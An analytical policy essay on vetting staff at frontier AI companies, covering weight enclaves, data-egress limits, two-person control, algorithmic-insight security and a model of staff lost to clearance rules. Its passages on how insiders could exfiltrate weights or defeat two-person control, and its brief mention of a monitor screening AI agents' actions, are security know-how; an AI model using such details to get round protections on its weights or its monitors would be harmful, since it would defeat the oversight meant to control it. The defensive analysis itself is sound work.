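A contacts test can easily turn into a test of origin, since its false alarms would fall mostly on people with families in a few countries. The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked as an engineer at Los Alamos, shows the harm this can do. In the late 1990s, investigators looking for the source of a suspected leak to China settled on him. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts in December 1999, and he spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty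 to one count of mishandling data, the government dropped the rest, and the judge apologised to him. Investigators never showed that he had given China anything. The laboratory's former head of counterintelligence said that Lee's ethnicity was a main reason for suspecting him. The China Initiative later left many scientists afraid that they too would be suspected because of their ethnicity.

Lee had copied secret files onto tapes, so he wasn't blameless. But investigators spent time looking for a Chinese suspect, and if there was a leak, it may have come from somewhere else.

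Calls to look harder at foreign staff have grown since the arrest at OpenAI. Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, called the situation at AI companies a national security threat, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. An official at the Department of Transportation, which uses AI to check the people it funds for links to the Chinese leadership and Russian oligarchs, takes a narrower view. He said the checks look at where someone's money comes from, not at nationality, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links*. Money is a good thing to ask about because, unlike a birthplace, a foreign salary is something an honest researcher can give up.

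A company could check its vetting for profiling by comparing outcomes across cases. An American from Ohio whose in-laws live in Chengdu should get roughly the same questions as Jun, and a Chinese citizen with no close family or property left in China should get through more easily than either. If reviewers regularly clear the American and delay the Chinese citizen, they are judging origin, whatever the official criteria are. A developer that puts only a handful of people through its deepest checks wouldn't have enough cases in each group for a meaningful comparison.

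## Is it enough to vet only the people who can reach the weights?

Vetting only the people who can reach the weights would protect a finished model fairly well. It would do much less to stop a foreign state from learning how the developer built the model, because far more people know that, and they can pass it on without copying a file.

The narrow proposal appeals to employers because it would spare most researchers from vetting. A company would put a small group through checks like those for a security clearance. Everyone else, including most of the foreign staff, would work through systems that don't expose the weights. How small the group could be depends on what access each job needs.

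### Who needs to touch the weights

In its 2024 report, RAND advises developers to cut the number of people with access to the weights. This is feasible because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and few jobs require anyone to read the whole file. RAND suggests putting a copy-resistant interface between staff and the weights. Staff send in a question or a job, a server holding the weights runs it, and only the result comes back. Such interfaces are part of SL3, the security level at which a system should also withstand insiders.

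Four kinds of work run on systems that hold the weights: training, serving (running the finished model for users), fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). Not everyone who does this work needs to be able to copy the weights.

| Work | What it does with the weights | Who has to be able to copy them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewrites them for weeks or months and saves copies along the way | Engineers who run the cluster and its storage |
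| Serving | Loads a copy onto every group of chips that answers users | Engineers who install the model |
| Fine-tuning | Changes them with further training | Nobody else, if staff can send data and settings to an automated system |
| Interpretability | Reads the values inside the model as it works | Often the researchers, unless they send in code and get back only results |
| Testing and product work | Sends questions and reads the answers | Nobody |

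Interpretability is the hardest of these to do through an interface. A researcher looks at the numbers inside one part of the model, forms a guess, writes a few lines of code to test it and looks again. With direct access to the weights, she can do this dozens of times a day. If an interface returns only summaries, she waits longer for each answer and sees only what she thought to ask for. Many people in this field study whether models are safe, so a strict rule about weight access would slow some safety research more than it would slow product work.

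Some people who can reach the weights aren't researchers. Administrators run the storage, security staff hold the encryption keys, and technicians replace broken chips in data centres that often belong to another company. A developer would lose few scientists by requiring clearance-style checks for these jobs, but it would have to persuade any outside data centre owner to vet its staff too.

Published estimates of how many people have sensitive access are scarce and rough. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote the 2023 memo about the company's security, guessed that "thousands" of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets. He thought probably only "dozens" at any one company needed the key details of a given breakthrough. Both guesses concern techniques rather than weights. The number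 of people who need to copy weights could well be in the dozens too, but a company that has never tried to limit access may have hundreds who can copy them.

Cutting that number works much as vetting does. If each person has the same small chance *b* of working for a foreign service, the chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one spy is

1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*.

Suppose one person in a thousand is a spy, the same invented rate as five in a staff of 5,000. Among 2,000 people with weight access, the chance of at least one spy is 86 per cent. A check that catches 80 per cent of spies would reduce that to 33 per cent. Cutting the group to 400 without vetting anyone would have the same effect, and no honest employee would lose a job. With only 40 people, also unvetted, the chance is 4 per cent.

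The formula understates the risk from small groups, because a foreign service would try to get its recruit into these jobs. So it makes sense to vet the 40 people thoroughly, even after cutting the group.

### Keeping the weights in an enclave

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could build all this. Its writers belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together company security staff, former officials and data centre operators. The project aims to let companies reach SL5 quickly if they ever choose to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the target as three to six months from the decision. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, so a company that wanted cleared staff would have to start clearing them before it decided to pursue SL5.

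The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To defend against this attacker, it proposes keeping the weights in a "Weight Enclave", a closed network inside a single building. The enclave sits within a larger closed network where staff do the rest of their work on the most sensitive models. Neither network connects to the internet. Only software the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in the enclave, and nobody can write and run new code there.

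Hardware at the enclave's edge also limits how much data can leave. If the model takes up *S* and the limit is *r* per day, copying it out takes at least *S* / *r* days. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set a figure for the limit. At ten gigabytes a day, for example, a thief would need 200 days to copy out a two-terabyte model, even if he used the whole allowance and nobody noticed.

The draft concedes that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. A popular chatbot doesn't meet this condition. If it sends out a billion two-kilobyte answers a day, two terabytes leave every day, which is as much data as the model itself. The draft is mainly meant for a developer that uses its models for its own AI research on a closed network. A model that is sold widely has to run on many servers at many sites, with more engineers and technicians near the weights,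 so more people would need vetting and the technical limits would be weaker.

Two-person control is the other main safeguard. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a weight custodian, and the company can split a cryptographic key between them so that neither can act alone. A single spy among the custodians would then need an accomplice. If two of 40 custodians were spies and the company paired custodians at random, the two spies would be paired once in 780 times, so at 20 operations a week they would probably work together within a year. An honest partner who approves everything without reading it would give a lone spy the same opportunity. Still, Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule particularly important because a private company's vetting may miss a sophisticated spy.

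#### Five levels of staff

The draft assigns every job in the company one of five "sensitivity levels", from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to weight custodian (SenL-5). Each level adds duties to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Checks | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, audits of computer accounts | Sign a standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
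| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The same, plus interviews with the person and their references | Give notice of travel and accept two-person control |
| SenL-5 | The same, with intensive monitoring | Follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. New staff can start with provisional access while the checks continue if the company adds other safeguards. The duties in the middle of the table might have exposed Linwei Ding, but only if Google had given him a level where they applied. He was an engineer who worked on Google's AI supercomputers and, as far as is publicly known, never took any weights.

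### How the small group grows

Two rules in the draft would make it much less narrow than its five levels suggest.

Staff at all five levels fill in the disclosure form, a "Private SF-86" modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, so even a recruiter or an accountant would give the company a detailed account of her background. Only the upper levels face interviews and close monitoring. But a researcher who would rather resign than answer questions about her family and debts would still get the form on her first day, whatever her job, which the narrow proposal was supposed to prevent. Just Security's plan, by contrast, keeps the detailed questionnaire for the top group.

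The other rule requires every terminal on the larger closed network to be in a "Red Zone", a sealed space built like the rooms where officials read the most secret intelligence. Only people at SenL-5 may enter one without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 colleague must stay with anyone at SenL-4 the whole time, and the company logs what the SenL-4 employee does.

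This matters for researchers who never touch the weights. Anyone who writes training code for the most sensitive models, or runs experiments with them, would work on the closed network and therefore in a Red Zone. If 300 researchers worked in these rooms at once and one custodian could escort five of them, the company would need 60 custodians on duty who did nothing else. Raising the researchers to SenL-5 would be cheaper, and the top level would then include much of the research staff.

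The draft is version 0.1, and this may be an oversight that a later version fixes. Adding a level that lets people enter the rooms alone but gives them no power over the weights would solve most of the problem.

The rooms might also put people off. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device or make a video call. A researcher who was willing to answer questions about her relatives might still prefer an employer that let her work from home and keep her phone with her.

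Jun, the invented researcher from Wuhu, studies how models change during training, so he has to compare copies of the weights saved at different points. Under the draft he would write his analysis outside the enclave, test it on a smaller model and submit it for signing. The enclave would run it and send back a few charts. He would never hold a file he could copy, which would make it far easier for a cautious reviewer to approve him. But his desk would be in a Red Zone, so he would still need an escort or the vetting level reserved for weight custodians. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard.

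### What people carry in their heads

The enclave does little to stop someone from stealing an idea. Under the limit of ten gigabytes a day, a 100-kilobyte document describing a new training method would get through in less than a second. An employee who understands the method could also share it without sending a document.

RAND's July 2026 report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on expert consultations, a literature review and a comparison of existing protections with those each threat would require. It identifies 44 ways to steal an insight, compared with 38 for weights, and defines five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5), each matched to a class of attacker. Some insights can be conveyed in a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, according to the report.

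The experts judged it highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, to work through people or exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. Even an amateur can meet a researcher at a party. Many leaks come from loyal employees who let things slip in conference talks and casual conversation. Clearance-style vetting looks for disloyalty and weak points such as debt, so it would pass most of these people. Training them, or not telling them the secret, would help more.

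These ratings are judgements, not counts of real thefts. The method resembles that of RAND's 2024 report, whose feasibility scores were rough averages of expert opinion. Most of those experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and some disagreed significantly with one another. RAND interviewed 32 people for that report, of whom 14 worked at frontier developers and only two specialised in insider threats. Such experts are probably better at describing how a secret could leak than at estimating how often a vetted employee would leak it.

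#### What it takes to protect an insight

At ISL1 and ISL2, a company needs little beyond good ordinary security. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and a programme to detect insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 would require isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on remote work, travel and whom researchers may talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with research more than protecting weights does, because the secrets are part of everyone's daily work. They think some of the measures might be impossible without the government.

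They describe what it would take to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker, and leave each company to decide whether adopting these levels is worth it. They write that a company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought an adversary was more likely to go after the weights. That combination is close to the narrow proposal.

### The case for vetting everyone

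Aschenbrenner would reject vetting only the people who can reach the weights. In Situational Awareness, he argued that techniques need protection against states years before weights do, because researchers are already working out the methods for the most powerful future models. He thought stealing GPT-4 without the recipe wouldn't help China much.

To withstand a determined state, he wrote, all research staff would have to work in secure rooms, hold clearances and undergo "extreme personnel vetting", including regular tests of their integrity. They would face constant monitoring and have much less freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. He believed only the government could do this, since a company can't threaten someone with prison for leaking or call on the skills of the intelligence agencies. Even if this slowed American research by 10 per cent, he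 thought the country would be better off than if it worked at full speed and lost everything.

His argument depends on how much a stolen technique is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, thanks to better algorithms. A thief who closed a gap of *m* months would then save a factor of

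2^(*m*/8)

in computing power. A one-year gap is worth a factor of 2.8 and a two-year gap a factor of 8. Aschenbrenner assumed an annual gain of about 3.2, which is nearly the same rate. He got to his much larger estimate, 10 to 100 times the computing power, by assuming that American companies would be years ahead. At his rate a factor of 10 takes two years and a factor of 100 takes four.

Even a factor of eight overstates what a rival two years behind would gain from a theft, because the rival would have discovered some of the methods itself. Researchers also published much of what they found between 2012 and 2023, so the estimate measures how fast the whole field improved and doesn't show how much of the gain depended on secrets. Still, if a company could keep methods worth even a factor of two secret, its rivals would have to buy twice as many chips to keep up.

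Aschenbrenner's best historical example is Enrico Fermi's measurement, in the autumn of 1940, of how graphite behaves in a nuclear reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him, after an argument, not to publish it. A few months later Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite wrongly. Without a published result to check against, the German project chose heavy water, which was a dead end. Historians give other reasons for the German failure, but the episode shows how much one withheld fact can matter. It also weakens the case for a strict clearance rule, because Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he kept the secret.

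His other example weakens the case for requiring clearances. Quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street keep their lead without government vetting, even though they depend on methods that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. But these firms are guarding against competitors, who rarely bribe or blackmail the way an intelligence service can. Many of them also pay people who leave to stay out of the industry for months, whereas California courts won't enforce an agreement not to join a competitor.

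### What the thief wants

How much the narrow proposal gives up depends on what a foreign state would do with what it stole.

If the danger is misuse, the weights matter most. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company, a thief who can run it is dangerous even if he doesn't know how the developer trained it. Keeping the weights in an enclave with a few dozen well-vetted custodians is therefore close to the right answer against misuse.

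If the danger is that a rival state builds equally good models, stolen weights help only for a while. On the eight-month estimate, the computing power needed to match a stolen model from scratch halves every eight months, so after two years it is an eighth of what it was. A stolen technique can improve every later model, at least until rivals work it out for themselves. Against this danger, vetting only the people who can reach the weights would protect the less valuable secret, because hundreds of researchers who know the company's best insights would still face only the usual checks.

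If a model can do AI research by itself, a state that stole its weights could use it to find new techniques, even if that state had been far behind. Aschenbrenner called this the scenario that worried him most, and the SL5 draft considers it too. The weights would then be the most valuable thing to steal, because they could supply the research insights as well. Even today, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The case for vetting only the people who can reach the weights therefore gets stronger as the companies get closer to automating their own research.

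Insights also move between companies. Researchers who leave Google DeepMind for a rival still know how DeepMind trains its models. A technique that several companies know is only as safe as it is at the least careful of them. A developer therefore can't protect its insights on its own for long, whatever it spends on vetting, though it can protect its weights, since an engineer who resigns leaves the file behind.

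### Compartments for a few techniques

As a middle option between vetting a few dozen people and vetting everyone, a company could restrict its most valuable techniques to named groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this their main principle for protecting insights, to reduce both the number of places that store a complete insight and the number of people who know all of it.

The company would pick a technique, list the people who have to know how it works, and keep the code in a separate store that only they can open. Other researchers could still use the technique by calling finished software, much as a programmer uses a database without reading its source code. Anyone who moved to another project would lose access.

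Aschenbrenner's "dozens" can be used to estimate how many people this might involve. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers protects five techniques. Each technique has a group of 40 people, and another ten people combine the techniques in the main training run. At most 210 people would then need deeper checks. A spy in one group would learn one of the five techniques. The ten who combine them would know all five, so they would need the same scrutiny as weight custodians. At least 790 researchers could keep working as they do now.

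Compartments have drawbacks that the arithmetic leaves out. Researchers get ideas from one another's work, and a team that can't see why a neighbouring team's model improved may spend months finding out. Managers also have to recognise an important technique early enough to restrict it. By the time an experiment has clearly succeeded, more people may have heard about it at lunch or read the results on a shared page than are in the group meant to keep it secret.

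A compartment also can't keep out someone whose job requires access to it. Ding pasted Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Giving each group a separate code store would have reduced what he could open. But he worked on the software for Google's AI supercomputers, so he would probably have been in the group with access to that code.

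OpenAI's information tenting is a partial version of this. Reuters' sources say its shared code exposes many projects, and OpenAI says its most sensitive work isn't there. If both are right, the company has restricted access to a few projects and left most of its code open to staff. That may be a sensible compromise, or OpenAI may have underestimated how much a rival could learn from the shared code.

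Once competitors have published a secret technique or worked it out, the company can open the group to other staff and stop the extra checks. A researcher might more readily agree to report her travel for a year, during one training run, than for as long as she has the job.

### Whether a company can do the vetting itself

Thiergart and colleagues list this question first among the open questions in their draft. They call their five levels the strongest "feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, and think that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law to go further. Aschenbrenner was more pessimistic. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a private crash security programme, China would probably still get the weights of the most powerful models if it made that its top priority. The expert thought only something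 like a government project could cut the chance below 10 per cent.

This weakness matters more for the broad position, which relies far more heavily on vetting than the narrow one. If a company's check misses a spy among its weight custodians, the enclave, the data limit and the second approver can still stop him. But a spy among the researchers in a compartment already has the secret he wants, and the company may never find out.

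Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 report and helped write the 2026 one. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposes that DCSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, design the screening for staff with access to sensitive systems, taking into account how quickly companies need to hire. He expects that this may require exceptions to employment law, which considerably limits private vetting. He also wants clear procedures for staff who receive threats, and possibly special protection for those who could undermine security on their own.

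Nevo doubts that companies will do enough on their own, for much the same competitive reasons that discourage a single company from vetting alone. When he wrote this in 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders.

His plan includes faster clearances for key people in the industry, so that agencies can share classified warnings with them. This could get round the sponsorship rule, because a weight custodian who has to read classified reports on how foreign services recruit people like her has a real need for access. There would be very few such cases by DCSA's standards, but this would work only for citizens.

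For everyone else, Nevo points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules require the private companies that run American nuclear power plants to vet workers, but only those who will enter protected areas unescorted. Before granting access, the companies check employment, credit and criminal records, ask about character, and arrange a psychological assessment. Supervisors then have to watch for worrying changes in behaviour. The workers don't have to be citizens, and anyone the company turns down can ask for a review.

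The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's vetting of plant workers is probably the best existing model for weight custodians, though it was designed mainly to keep out saboteurs, who have to be in the plant to do damage. It would protect algorithmic insights less well, because a researcher can give those away after going home. The commission can impose its rules because nobody may run a nuclear plant without its licence. Frontier developers need no federal licence to train a model, so Congress would have to find another way to make them comply.

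## How many staff would each vetting policy cost?

On middle estimates, a developer with 1,000 researchers would lose the work of about 11 of them if 50 posts required a clearance, and of nearly 600 if every post did. The difference is mostly due to citizenship, because a company of that size can probably find 50 people able to hold a clearance but can't find 1,000. Both figures come from a simple illustrative model, not a published study.

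### The model

Three shares reduce a research staff of *N* people to a pool of *C* who could hold a clearance:

*C* = *N* × eligible share × willing share × approved share.

The eligible are citizens, the willing are those who would go through the process, and the approved are those whom adjudicators would then clear. Suppose that *P* posts need a cleared person, and that each person waits *t* months for the decision out of the *T* months she stays at the company. If *P* is no larger than *C*, the company can fill every post and loses only the waiting time:

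loss = *P* × *t*/*T*.

If *P* is larger than *C*, the extra posts stay empty as well:

loss = (*P* − *C*) + *C* × *t*/*T*.

The loss is measured in full-time staff. A loss of 17 means the company gets as much done as if 17 of its people had been away the whole time.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. Half are eligible, 90 per cent of those are willing, and adjudicators approve 95 per cent of the willing. The pool is then 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 427.5 people. If each waits eight months and stays for 24 months, the losses are as follows.

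| Posts that need a clearance | Empty posts | Lost to waiting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 400 | 0 | 133 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 572.5 | 142.5 | 715 |

For each additional vetted post up to about 427, a developer loses an average of one-third of a staff member. Beyond that, it loses one staff member per post, because nobody is left to fill the post.

### Which input matters most

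The evidence on citizenship, refusals and waiting times gives better inputs than these round numbers. In the middle case, 61 per cent of research staff were citizens, with a range from 40 to 75 per cent. If adjudicators refused between a tenth and a half of naturalised citizens and nobody else, they would approve between 83 and 97 per cent of eligible staff. The average wait for a Top Secret clearance is eight months, though ClearanceJobs says that many applicants wait about six months to a year, or longer. Researchers probably stay for two to four years.

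Staff's willingness to be vetted is the weakest input, since nobody has asked frontier researchers about it. The low value of 75 per cent is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that everyone in CSET's survey who dislikes defence work would also refuse vetting. The high value of 99 per cent is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that people would refuse vetting about as rarely as Google staff resigned over Project Maven.

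If 61 per cent of staff are eligible, 90 per cent of those are willing and 95 per cent of those are approved, the pool is about 522 people. With an eight-month wait and a three-year stay, the loss is 11 staff for 50 posts, 89 for 400 and 594 for all 1,000. The next table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Input | Range, best to worst | Loss, 50 posts | Loss, 400 posts | Loss, 1,000 posts |
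|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 75% to 40% | 11 | 89 to 134 | 501 to 734 |
| Willing share | 99% to 75% | 11 | 89 | 554 to 662 |
| Approved share | 97% to 83% | 11 | 89 | 586 to 646 |
| Wait | 6 to 12 months | 8 to 17 | 67 to 133 | 565 to 652 |
| Stay | 4 to 2 years | 8 to 17 | 67 to 133 | 565 to 652 |

The number of posts covered affects staff losses far more than any of the uncertain inputs, and a company or government can choose it. If a rule covers 50 posts, only 25 staff are lost even with every input at its worst, whereas if it covers all 1,000, about 370 are lost even with every input at its best.

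For a rule that covers everyone, the most important uncertainty is the share of citizens, which a developer could quickly look up in its hiring records. For a rule that covers only 50 posts, citizenship, willingness and refusals don't affect the result, because the pool is so much larger than the number of posts. Only the wait and the length of stay matter.

Faster clearances would therefore reduce losses by the largest proportion under the narrow policy. The government's goal for initial Top Secret clearances was 114 days, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Meeting that goal would cut the loss from 11 staff to about five with 50 posts, but only from 594 to about 533 with 1,000 posts.

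### Clearances compared with other rules

The same arithmetic can be used to compare a clearance rule with the alternatives. A company that vetted its own staff could accept people of any nationality, so the eligible share would be 100 per cent. Suppose the company took two months to check each person and approved 83 to 95 per cent of those willing to be vetted.

| Policy | Posts covered | Loss |
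|---|---|---|
| Clearances for weight custodians | 50 | 11 |
| Clearances for custodians and for people who know the most valuable techniques | 250 | 56 |
| Company vetting of all researchers, any nationality | 1,000 | 190 to 295 |
| No foreign persons, and no vetting | 1,000 | 240 |
| Clearances for all researchers | 1,000 | 594 |

Barring foreign persons, as the June order to Anthropic did, would lose a developer about as many staff as having the company vet everyone. But the ban would leave the remaining 760 people unchecked, whereas company vetting would cover all 1,000. Requiring clearances for everyone would lose more than twice as many staff as either policy, because it would exclude green card holders and make everyone else wait.

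### What the model leaves out

*Interim access* would remove most of the loss from waiting. The Performance Accountability Council wants agencies to make preliminary decisions within 45 days for most high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, by the end of fiscal year 2028. At that speed, the loss for 50 posts would be about two staff. The loss for all 1,000 posts would still be about 500, because an interim decision doesn't help someone who isn't eligible.

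Temporary access can also outlast the reason for it. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim access to the most secret intelligence for up to six months, so that new officials could start work during their investigations. Homeland Security News Wire, citing MS Now, reports that a presidential aide worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the clearance process, and declined several times to start it. She has since received a clearance. An AI company in the middle of a training run would be under similar pressure to let a valuable engineer keep working without completing vetting.

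The model averages the waiting over three years, but if a rule applied to everyone from the same day, all the waiting by current staff would fall in the first months. If they kept their access until a decision arrived, only new hires would lose time, and the company would lose current staff gradually, as some were refused.

A company could lose more people from posts that need no vetting than from posts that do. Under the narrow policy, 950 researchers face no new checks, but some might resent being barred from the most sensitive jobs or expect vetting to be extended to them next. If one in fifty left for either reason, the company would lose 19 people, compared with 11 lost to waiting. Nobody has measured how many would leave, and this is probably the biggest gap in the estimate for narrow policies.

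Skills don't transfer as easily as the model assumes, so not every clearable researcher could take any vetted post. If 50 specialists run the training cluster and nobody else can do their jobs, the company has to clear those 50, but on the middle inputs only about 26 of them could hold a clearance. The loss then rises from 11 staff to about 30.

*Other work* for people who are waiting or refused lowers the estimate again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence. On 7 August the company found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on it to more secure research systems. In the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Computing power for other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall.

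If waiting researchers could recover the same share of their work, the loss for 50 posts would fall from 11 to about two. That is optimistic, because chips are easier to reassign than people and the figures don't show that the other experiments were worth as much. Broader rules also leave less room for reassignment, since a company that vets everyone has no unrestricted research to move people to.

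### When a few researchers matter most

The model counts every researcher equally, but some produce far more than others. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) found that about 80 per cent of papers came from the most productive 20 per cent of authors, after dividing credit for joint papers among the co-authors.

If that held at a developer with 1,000 researchers, the top 200 would each produce four times the average and the other 800 a quarter of it. Losing 11 people from the top group would reduce output as much as losing 44 average researchers, while losing 11 of the others would reduce it by less than losing three. The loss therefore depends heavily on whom a policy covers. The people who know the best unpublished techniques are more likely to be in the top group than weight custodians are.

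Paper counts are a crude measure of research output. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) tries to improve on them with a survey that asked professors at roughly 150 major American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. A researcher who expects to achieve more with an extra dollar of funding should be willing to give up more salary for it. The median respondent would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding.

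Bertolotti and colleagues estimate from the answers that within a major field, a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The ratio falls to about 29 within narrower fields and with more controls. They consider these figures plausible upper bounds, but the method relies on people's beliefs about their own productivity, which could be too high or too low.

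They also attribute only about half of the variation in scientific output to productivity, and most of the rest to differences in funding and time. At an AI company, some of a leading researcher's value probably comes from the computing power she controls, which the company could give to her replacement.

None of this research covers AI company staff, and productivity patterns differ between fields. *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity* (2018) found that output among Italian professors was highly unequal on average, but that the pattern varied across 180 fields.

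Pay is the most direct evidence of how much researchers at AI companies differ in ability, but it probably exaggerates the differences. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers at frontier developers earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. It argues that a small advantage in ability can produce a gap that large, because one person's improvement to a model reaches all its users and a company can't get the same result by hiring more people.

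In Epoch AI's example, a company has enough computing power for ten large experiments. A star researcher gets three useful insights from them, and a very good researcher gets two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because the company can still run only ten experiments and these researchers tend to find the same two insights. On these numbers, a company that lost its star to a vetting rule would lose a third of its insights, which is serious but far less than the nine-tenths that the pay gap implies. Epoch AI also says it knows of no good way to measure how good a researcher is, so the true figure could be higher.

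If a rule covers everyone, which of its most important people the company keeps is also partly a matter of chance. Suppose ten of the 1,000 people matter more than anyone else, and that citizenship is unrelated to ability. On the middle inputs, each has a 48 per cent chance of being ineligible, unwilling or refused. The company would lose almost five of the ten on average, and would have about a one in 670 chance of keeping them all. Senior researchers are more likely to have become citizens, which somewhat improves the chance of keeping them.

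### What changes when models do more of the research

Both Anthropic and OpenAI say AI now does a large part of their research work. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day.

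eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that that figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still choose the research priorities. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic's figures suggest the same. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up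 from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that the model can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area it measured.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The most cautious figure is from Anthropic's August risk report, which said that research was significantly faster with AI but that the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

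In the model, if AI lets each researcher do *k* times as much, a company of *N* people needs only *N*/*k* for the same work. With 522 clearable people out of 1,000, it could fill every post once *k* reaches about 1.9. The share of work lost would then fall from 59 per cent to 22, because the only remaining loss would be waiting time.

This works only if the company gives the remaining frontier jobs to people who can hold a clearance. If it halved its research staff without regard to citizenship, the pool of eligible staff would halve too, and it would still lose 59 per cent of its work. Choosing staff by citizenship would probably be illegal unless the government required it. Developers have so far used their higher productivity to do more research while hiring quickly, so the number of posts may never fall.

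The people who remain would also matter more. Epoch AI expects that as research turns into managing AI agents, people with deep research intuition and management experience will gain the most. Agent use at OpenAI is already very uneven. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures don't measure output, and they include some infrastructure staff and managers whom OpenAI counts as researchers. But if someone who directs that many agents waited eight months for a clearance, her colleagues would have to take over supervising a lot of work.

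She would also be a more useful recruit for a foreign intelligence service. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. The company says a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out and blocks about one decision in 47,000. Clearance investigators can't vet an agent, so the checks on the person directing it matter more.

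Good judgement about what to research may become less scarce. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude judged the model's suggestion better than the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The comparison favours the model because the human had gone wrong in every case. If the trend continues, though, the company would depend less on a few exceptional people, and losing one of them to a vetting rule would do less harm.

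Planning clearances around this would be hard, because the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, while a Top Secret clearance takes eight months. If a developer chose its sensitive posts today, some of those jobs would have changed by the time its staff were cleared.
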